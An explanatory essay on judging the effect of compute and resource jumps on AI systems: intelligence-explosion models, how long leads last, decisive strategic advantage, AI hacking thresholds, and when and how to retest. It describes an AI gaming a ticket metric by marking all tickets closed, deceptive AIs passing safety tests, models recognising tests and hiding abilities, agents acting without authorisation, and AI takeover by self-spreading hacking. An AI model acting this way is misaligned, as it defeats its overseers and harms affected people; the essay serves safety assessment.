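In the simplest models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

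Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which works like r and has to be above 1:

- **Efficiency: 1.07.** AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers grows about 2.4 times.
- **Capability: 3.45.** Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them. In 49 percent of the runs, both returns were above 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

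The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate run from about 9 percent a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at any scale, to more than threefold a year.

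Using METR's newer estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months would raise the capability return to about 4.1 but hardly change the overall result, because efficiency is usually the limiting factor.

The amount of compute doesn't appear in Tadepalli's condition for an explosion, so a tenfold increase leaves the condition unchanged. The immediate effect of the increase depends on how much of the research AI can do. In the table, 1 is the output of the human researchers alone, and the AI can initially supply ten times their labor. The figures come from Tadepalli's formula, using his main value for how well tasks substitute for one another.

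| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output before | Output with ten times the compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 6.2 times |

If AI can do only half the tasks, progress soon has to wait for people to do the other half, and most of the extra compute is wasted. The same increase helps far more if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. An increase in resources that made little difference in one year could therefore make a large difference a year or two later.

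Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, a constraint that could make all these gains smaller. The model also never fully automates research, and it treats AI with better judgment than the best human researchers as merely more efficient. The last two choices may make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### How strong the feedback is today

Most of these estimates describe a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead try to measure the feedback that already exists. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research.

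Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each point raised productivity by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 percent. This rough calculation is based partly on how much AI companies say their engineers have sped up. It suggests that the feedback is currently too weak for progress to accelerate by itself, but they also find that it has been getting stronger.

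Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the training compute added five points to a model's score. If each point made research 9 percent more productive, the five points together would make it about 1.5 times as productive. At 15 percent a point, research would become twice as productive, and the improvements that followed would be enough to keep progress accelerating. The same jump in compute could therefore have a lasting effect later even if its effect now is only temporary.

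Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at narrow research tasks, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. An acceleration inside a laboratory could then have much less effect outside it. The feedback could also weaken as people, data or compute ran short, in which case the rapid progress would not last.

### How long each round of improvement takes

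The simple growth model assumes that software improves continuously, but a new AI model can't help with research until someone has trained it. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, a term he borrows from population growth and nuclear physics. A process that grows 2 percent per generation doubles in 35 generations. In a nuclear chain reaction that can take a tiny fraction of a second, but for AI models that each take three months it would take almost nine years.

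Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, prevents this. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each round could bring a larger percentage gain than the last, so a dangerously rapid takeoff remains possible.

Extra compute can shorten only some parts of a round. Suppose training takes three months, and human work and real-world tests take another month. If ten times the compute makes training ten times as fast, the round falls from 4 months to 1.3. Another tenfold increase only brings it down to 1.03. A company may also choose to train a larger model for the same three months.

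Better software can also shorten training. In an example from Forethought, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency lets a developer cut training time to a third and still use ten times the effective compute. But Ord doubts that any important part of the process can become arbitrarily short. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

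### Telling acceleration apart from growing compute

After a resource jump, an assessor can look for acceleration by timing several successive doublings. A single fast doubling right after the jump is consistent with both a one-off gain and continuing acceleration. In the simple model, the jump shortens all the doublings by the same factor. Doublings that take 5, 7 and 10 weeks point to a one-off gain that is fading, while doublings that take 5, 4 and 3 weeks point to continuing acceleration.

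The comparison works only if compute then stays fixed. Suppose φ is exactly 1, ε is 0.25 and software initially doubles at a rate of once a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the next three doublings take about 10, 8 and 6.5 months. Software progress would stop speeding up as soon as compute stopped growing, even though these shortening intervals look like an explosion. The same problem affects historical estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues say may be too high because compute was growing throughout the period they cover.

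The same improvement can also look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Ord points out that steady progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A time horizon could go to infinity just because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test.

A more useful measure is how much compute a developer needs to get a fixed result, tracked month by month. Developers could calculate this from their own training runs and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish it. They also ask developers to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

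## Judging whether a gain gives strategic power over rivals

Even a large capability gain may give an AI system's owner no power over anyone else. Suppose a company's system becomes able to find weaknesses in a rival's software within a day. If the rival's own system finds and fixes the same weaknesses within an hour, the company gains no advantage. If the rival would need a year to build such a system, the company could gain a large one. An assessor therefore has to study the rivals as well as the system.

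The post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* shows how easily people confuse a lead over rivals with absolute capability. It argues that small differences in intelligence have huge effects near the top of the human range, because Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more. One reader replied that Einstein found so much new physics because he was slightly ahead of everyone else, so his success is almost no evidence of what intelligence can do in absolute terms. A slight lead may still be what matters for strategic power, but its effect would disappear if several rivals had systems at the same level.

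The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. Bostrom defines it more strictly, as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could be a country, a company or an AI. It might never use the advantage, or might try and fail.

### Whether gradual progress could produce a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage seems most likely after a rapid takeoff, when one project leaps ahead before others can respond. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued that slower progress could produce one too. He assumed that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument had four steps:

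1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough for a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as 30 years was.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. A project could keep its lead for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the last step. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time:

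lead in months = ideas only the leader has ÷ ideas the rival gains per month

Suppose the leader has 120 secret ideas and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, nine from public research and one from its own, so the lead is 12 months. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, and the same 120 secrets give a lead of only 1.2 months. The leader would need 1,200 secrets to stay a year ahead.

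Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally. The car in front gets a little farther ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds becomes much smaller. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

A leader keeps its lead longer if its rivals don't share the source of its speed. A resource jump that reaches only one project therefore gives a more lasting lead than cheaper chips for everyone, which speed up rivals too. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

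A project that keeps its work secret and sells nothing earns less and may fall behind one that trades. Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism. A reader added that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure that this would outweigh how much the lead shrinks automatically.

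The 30-year figure is a judgment about history rather than a measurement, so the range of 0.3 to 3 years is very rough. The correction is more useful to an assessor because it doesn't depend on that figure. A lead that looks safe at today's pace may shrink to weeks if everyone speeds up.

### When a small improvement crosses a threshold

A short lead matters more when a small improvement makes something newly possible. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve gradually for centuries until one is first able to reach the next island.

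Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, has applied this idea to takeover by AI. People who watch only for superintelligence may miss a less intelligent system that has the few "crucial capabilities" it needs to take over. Hacking might be one. Suppose an AI uses each computer it captures to attack others. Like a chain reaction, the attack dies out if each captured computer leads to fewer than one more, on average, before defenders respond, and grows if it leads to more than one. A slight improvement in hacking could therefore turn an attack that would die out into one that grows, even if the system's general intelligence barely changed.

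A compute overhang doesn't normally have a threshold like this, because a slightly weaker system could have used the same spare chips a little earlier.

AI Impacts replies that when passing a threshold would be valuable, people work toward it in advance. In its example, guns become a hundred times as useful if their bullets travel just over 500 meters per second, but existing guns reach only 100 meters per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much per gun to pass the threshold. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent. They were a huge jump in explosive power per pound, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

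This is a good argument about economic value but a weaker one about power, because an expensive weapon can still defeat an opponent who has nothing comparable. The argument also relies on people being able to see the threshold in advance, as boatbuilders can see an island. Nobody knows exactly how good an AI must be at hacking before its attacks start to spread.

If people can see the threshold, several of them will probably aim for it and may reach it at about the same time. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It did not rule the world in that time, so being first across an important threshold isn't always enough to dominate rivals.

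AI Impacts expects no single moment when machines suddenly become competitive with people, even though an AI slightly better than people could replace them where a slightly worse one could not. People vary widely in skill, and an AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks.

### From no successes to success in every completed run

AISI measured a threshold in late 2026 using Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest cybersecurity test. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

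| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

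The conditions favored the attacker. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no person or AI was defending the network, although automated protection was running on its computers. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users, and its software lacked the latest security fixes. So the result doesn't mean that the models would succeed every time against a real company, or that a member of the public could get the released versions to attempt such an attack.

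The change was less abrupt on tests that give partial credit or have several levels of difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that average success on its simulated attack scenarios rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, average success rose from 17 to 39 percent at the "Hard" level, and neither model solved any challenges at the higher "Elite" level.

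A steady improvement can take a model from rarely completing a task to usually completing it when the task has many obstacles and allows many tries at each. Suppose a task has ten obstacles that a model must get past, with 40 independent tries at each. If each try has a 3 percent chance of success, the model completes the task 3 percent of the time. If the chance per try rises to 10 percent, it completes the task 86 percent of the time.

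Small numbers of runs also exaggerate the contrast. A system that succeeds in all 12 runs could have a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in all 12 runs, its true rate could still have been as high as 22 percent.

The result shows that an assessor shouldn't treat repeated failure on a pass-or-fail test as evidence that success is far away. A graded test, or a record of how far each failed run got, gives better warning. The result doesn't show that extra compute alone would get a system past such a threshold, because the two generations of models differ in more than their resources.

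It also leaves open how much power OpenAI gained over its rivals, because AISI has not yet published results on this network for other developers' models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network in April 2026, but its advantage was brief. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. The Decoder reports that AISI took this as a sign that the abilities came from broad improvements in AI rather than from something specific to Mythos.

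### How soon other developers catch up

The time open-weight models take to match a leading company's system is a rough measure of how long the company's lead lasts. Anyone can download and run these models, so once one matches the system, the company is no longer the only one with that level of ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared the release dates of open and closed models using a general index of AI progress. When its weights came out on November 4, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. Other well-known open models had been 71 to 175 days behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

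Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later model 6 to 7 months behind.

| Comparison | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
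| Mozilla, task length | Average from a fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Based on these figures, a lead in general ability usually seems to last months rather than years. But the figures count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a model internally for three months before release, and an open model matched it two months after release, the company was alone at that level for up to five months.

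An average lag can also be misleading about a particular threshold. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, stalled at around step 11 of 32 on the easier network that Mythos Preview completed in April. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will make the same large jumps in hacking ability as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Assuming that closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla calculates that their 4.4-month lead lets them do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the same lead lets them do tasks 2.3 times as long.

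People threatened by a new ability can also respond without matching it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders seem to be using some of that time. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

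Attackers are catching up too. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it linked partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new. As an ability spreads like this, the original leader loses its advantage, but the danger to everyone else may grow.

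### When two companies make the same discovery separately

The gap between leading companies can be even smaller than the gap between them and open models. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns which quantities a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications.

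*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) was published in early December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

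These cases are good evidence that neither company was far ahead in this kind of research. If one had been a year ahead, the other probably would not have found the same things so soon. The cases also support Kokotajlo's point that rivals can rediscover a secret without stealing it.

However, the dates are weak evidence of who made each discovery first. A company may hold a finished proof for weeks and release it only when it hears that a rival is about to publish. The cryptography statement was coordinated, so both companies would have appeared on the same day however far apart their discoveries were. Matching results also attract attention, while a discovery that only one company has made may remain unknown. Outsiders can't count those unknown discoveries, so they can't fairly estimate how often leads are short.

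The cases also don't show that a rival would quickly match a different kind of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both train large language models and read much of the same published research. A company with an unfamiliar method might keep its lead longer. Secrecy also slows a follower that relies on copying, like the one in Gan's model of a pause.

A secret discovery can also be valuable even if a rival soon makes it too. Both companies plan to switch to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, so even organizations that know about the weaknesses need months to protect themselves. Someone who kept such a discovery secret, and could exploit it in practice, might have at least that long to use it. Near-simultaneous discovery limits how long a company is the only one with an ability, but a few weeks may be enough for some purposes.

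### Comparing the lead with the time needed to use it

A simple test is to ask whether the owner could make its advantage permanent before others caught up:

a gain may be decisive if months of lead > months needed to make the advantage irreversible

Suppose two companies have equally capable systems, and one gets a large block of chips that quadruples its system's time horizon. That is two doublings, so at METR's recent rate the rival would need 7.2 months to catch up through ordinary progress. But the rival could instead spend two months renting chips and three months training a similar model. The lead is therefore five months if the rival learns of the gain immediately, and up to 7.2 months if the leader keeps it secret.

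The time the leader needs depends on what it wants to do. If designing new military equipment takes two months and building it takes 18, the total is 20 months, and the rival will catch up long before the equipment is ready. A plan that needs only software might take four months, which fits within the lead.

The plan must also work despite other people's responses. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's network in less than a day, but the owner of a real network could disconnect and rebuild it. The attacker's advantage would become irreversible only if it kept control or did lasting damage to its rivals' ability to respond. Governments could also intervene, even if no competing company had caught up.

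Because both numbers are uncertain, an assessor should compare ranges. Suppose the lead could be anything from 3 to 7 months and the software plan could take 2 to 12, with every value in each range equally likely and the two independent. The leader then has a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, even though the plan's midpoint of 7 months is longer than the lead's midpoint of 5. That chance is too high to ignore when the result would be permanent.

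The lead may also change while the plan is under way. If the extra chips let the leader do research 1.5 times as fast as its rival, its lead grows by half a month every month, so after six months a five-month lead has become eight. If the rival then rents enough chips to match the leader's speed, the lead stops growing, and the rival can do in 5.3 months the work that would have taken it eight at its old pace.

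## Deciding when to test a system again, and how

A safety test covers a system only under particular conditions, such as a million tokens per task and no internet access. If 300 test runs produce no harmful behavior, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1 percent. That figure no longer applies after a jump in resources, because the system may be able to do more and may also tend to act differently.

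### How an unchanged goal can become harmful

Arbital's *Context disaster* uses the term *context change* for an AI that is beneficial at first and becomes harmful as it gains capability. In the simplest case, the AI's goal stays the same but it has more options to choose from:

best option for the AI's goal in the narrow set: value to people > 0

best option for the same goal in the wider set: value to people < 0

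Not running the AI has a value of zero. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI to close as many support tickets as possible, then gives it access to the ticket database.

| Option | Tickets closed per hour | Value to the company | When the AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve customers' problems | 20 | +20 | Before and after |
| Send vague replies, so customers write back | 12 | −5 | Before and after |
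| Mark every ticket closed in the database | 5,000 | −1,000 | Only with database access |

Before the change, solving problems is the best way to close tickets, so the AI does well on every test. Afterward, the worst option in the table serves the same goal better. Extra compute can have this effect without any new permissions, because an AI that searches for longer may find an option it always had but never noticed.

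Developers can reduce the problem by widening the AI's options gradually and testing at each step. The company could first connect the AI to a copy of the database filled with invented tickets, where closing all 5,000 would do no damage. Many resource jumps are also easy to split into steps. For example, an owner who wants ten times the current token budget can first double it, then raise it to five times the original, and then to ten.

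Gradual steps help most when the first bad option is mild and easy to see, and when developers correct the goal as well as the behavior. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI built to make people smile learns to tickle them. Its programmers block the tickling, but a smarter version later works out that heroin would be more effective.

Gradual steps help much less if the AI understands that it is being watched. The philosopher John Danaher described the "safety test objection" to AI catastrophe scenarios, that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before release. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a stranger who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. You learn nothing by asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them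 over. Likewise, if a safe AI and a deceptive one would each pass a test 99 percent of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds that the AI is deceptive. Yudkowsky thought better evidence might come from monitoring the AI's reasoning for the first sign of an intention to hide something.

Testing in steps protects well against accidental harm but poorly against deliberate deception. It also helps measure what a system can do, provided that the system performs as well as it can.

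### What makes a company test again

Under its early safety policy, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training, having found that three months left too little time to test thoroughly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it quadruples in about seven months, so the fourfold and six-month triggers would have come at similar times.

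A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that system. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed
- within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

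Anthropic's policy doesn't list giving an existing model a larger inference budget or new tools as a reason for a new analysis. Each Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date could go unreported for almost seven months, though Anthropic may test such changes privately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests during development, before deployment, and for significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as major new features. One of its thresholds for dangerous hacking ability refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a proper test has to include tools from the start. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*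 said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

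The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, deals with resource jumps most directly. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which they can define by time, training compute, inference compute, user access or the tools a model has. If a planned change would materially undermine the earlier case for safety, they must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. The code gives extra inference compute and additional tools as examples of such changes.

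| Framework | Training compute | Elapsed time | Inference compute | New tools | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Only if the new model is significantly more capable or riskier | Every 3–6 months | Not named | Not named | Public release; large-scale autonomous research inside the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New frontier models | No fixed interval | Not named | Major new features | New release or a significant change in conditions |
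| Google DeepMind, 2025 | New or materially better models | No fixed interval | Only through better performance | Only through new capabilities | First external release |
| EU code, 2025 | Named | Usually every 6 months for the most capable models | Named | Named | Named |

Company frameworks are therefore most likely to miss a gain that comes from giving an unchanged model ten times the inference budget. They handle a larger training run better, because it produces a new model that the company has to assess before release. The same applies if a large company buys a small one's method and trains a frontier model with it. But the small company may have no framework at all, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on 100 times as many chips doesn't have to notify its developer.

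Customers can also create a resource jump by connecting an agent to a company database or raising its spending limit. The developer may know only that the agent is more active. A switch to faster chips can also happen without a new test, since none of the four frameworks makes speed a separate trigger.

A threshold's definition can exclude gains that come from new resources. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but only if AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of it. If a huge number of new chips doubled the pace by themselves, the doubling would not meet the threshold, even though other developers and the public would have just as little time to react.

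Outsiders can rarely see a change in budgets or permissions. One remedy is to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposes this as one of five principles for legislation, along with required testing and auditing. He says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could learn of a planned increase before it happens if their access includes the systems that set budgets.

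A trigger for retesting is useful only if the test result can change what the company does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development at its highest danger level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

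### Testing with more than the system now has

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test, using tools, prompts, compute and multiple attempts. Weak elicitation makes a system look safer than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent. An assessor who used only the standard setup would have underestimated the model. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, users could have reached the higher level of performance without new hardware.

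Developers have made this mistake in their own safety tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations under the first policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI plans to combine frequent, cheap tests with occasional, more rigorous ones.

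Because a test can miss some of a model's ability, and resources may grow afterward, assessors need a safety margin. The basic rule is

resources used in the test > largest resources the system could have before the next test

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a danger threshold. Testing again after each fourfold increase would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. A sudden tenfold increase would have exceeded the buffer before the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in 2024 because it had no method for confidently predicting how far a model was from a threshold.

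The rule is easier to apply to inference budgets, since an assessor can run the same model today with 40 times the tokens. The assessor can then plot the results against the budget, estimate where the curve reaches a dangerous level, and act before the system reaches that level. Estimating what a larger training run would produce is harder because the model doesn't exist yet.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic decided it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the decision was about where the research was heading.

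In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Experts with extensive access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the margin has to be wide enough to cover that disagreement.

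The time between the first warning and the conclusion can also be short. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the highest danger level for hacking. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the model at that level, "with the right tools and access". A company that waited for certainty before starting work on safeguards would have had less than four weeks' notice.

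### A test plan for ten times the budget and live internet access

Suppose a company's model can use up to 1 million tokens per task and has no internet access. The company wants to give it 10 million tokens and internet access, then test again in six months. The company worries most that the model could break into computer networks without human help. Before running anything, it decides that a 30 percent success rate on its private hacking tasks would call for stronger safeguards than it has.

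**Tasks.** The company writes 60 unpublished hacking tasks of varying difficulty and records how far each failed attempt gets. It adds 20 ordinary tasks that it knows the model can do. If the model starts failing these, something is wrong with the test. Another 300 scenarios each offer a harmful shortcut, such as using a password that someone left in a file.

It tests the model with budgets of 1, 2.5, 10 and 40 million tokens. The highest is four times the planned budget, to allow for better tools, better prompts and longer runs over the next six months.

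**Internet access.** The company runs the tasks at every budget with internet access off and on, keeping everything else the same. For the hacking tasks and the shortcut scenarios, "on" means a closed environment with saved web pages and imitation email, payment and cloud services. Running these tests on the live internet would be reckless after AISI's agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The company uses live access only for the ordinary tasks, with a person watching.

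**Elicitation.** The model gets five attempts at each hacking task, the best tools the company can find, and a way to summarize its work when its memory fills up. The company switches off the filters that would make the model refuse. At all four budgets, with access off and on, the hacking tasks use at most 32 billion tokens, about a quarter of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

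The results in the table are invented. The figure in brackets is roughly the highest true success rate consistent with each result. It is cautious because it is calculated as if all five attempts at a task succeed or fail together, which leaves only 60 independent results.

| Token budget | Internet off | Internet on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% (9%) | 6% (12%) |
| 2.5 million | 6% (12%) | 10% (18%) |
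| 10 million | 10% (18%) | 17% (27%) |
| 40 million | 14% (23%) | 26% (37%) |

The company should not make both changes together. The model appears to be safely below 30 percent at the planned 10 million tokens with internet access, but the company needs a fourfold margin, and at 40 million tokens the true rate could be as high as 37 percent. Testing the two changes separately would have missed this problem. The company could allow 10 million tokens without internet access, because the true rate at 40 million is then at most 23 percent, or it could allow internet access with 2.5 million tokens, because the true rate at 10 million is at most 27 percent.

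If the model takes none of the 300 harmful shortcuts, the true rate is probably below 1 percent in similar situations. But if the model handles 10,000 tasks a day and 1 percent of them offer a similar temptation, it could still take up to one harmful action a day on average. The company therefore also needs to monitor real use and be able to restore the old settings quickly. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20 percent.

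Any of these results should stop the change:

- The highest plausible success rate at four times the planned budget is 30 percent or more.
- The model seeks money, accounts or computers that its task doesn't require, or hides what it has done.
- The model reaches anything outside the closed environment.
- The ordinary tasks start failing at larger budgets, which makes the hacking results unreliable.
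- The result at 40 million tokens is well above what the three smaller budgets predicted, so the company can't trust its forecast.

If none of these happens, the company can start with 1 percent of tasks and expand over several weeks. It should test again before the six months are up if it raises the budget, adds a tool, or learns of a setup that gets noticeably better results from the model. An incident in real use unlike anything in the tests is also a reason to repeat them.

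### How a test can mislead

An assessor can tell that a budget is too small when many runs end because the model has used up its tokens, often partway through a promising approach, and the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. The assessor should keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the test has covered the full safety margin. If the money runs out first, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

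A saturated test has the opposite problem, because its tasks have become too easy. The model solves nearly all of them even with the smallest budget, so a flat score after adding tokens or internet access is no reason for reassurance. A score that levels off at 50 percent needs a different explanation, such as missing tools, faulty tasks or a real limit of the model. Reading the failed attempts usually helps to distinguish these causes.

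Extrapolation goes wrong when several curves fit the data but give different predictions beyond it. In the invented results with internet access, success rises from 6 percent at 1 million tokens to 17 percent at 10 million. One curve through these points adds 11 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and another multiplies the rate by 2.8. Both come within about a point of the 10 percent result at 2.5 million tokens. At 100 million, the first predicts 28 percent and the second 48, which fall on opposite sides of the company's threshold. The result at 40 million, 26 percent, is closer to the first curve's 24 than to the second's 32, but 60 tasks are too few to show which curve is right. The assessor should test at the larger budget or plan for the higher prediction.

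No choice of curve can rule out an abrupt change outside the tested range. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly with scale, and lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It also warns that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

A model that recognizes a test may behave unusually well or hide what it can do. Sometimes it mentions the test in its reasoning. When it doesn't, the assessor can check whether it behaves differently in real use, or does far worse on tasks that require a dangerous skill than on similar harmless ones. A tenfold budget may make this problem worse, because the model has more time to notice that a website is fake or that an email account has no history.

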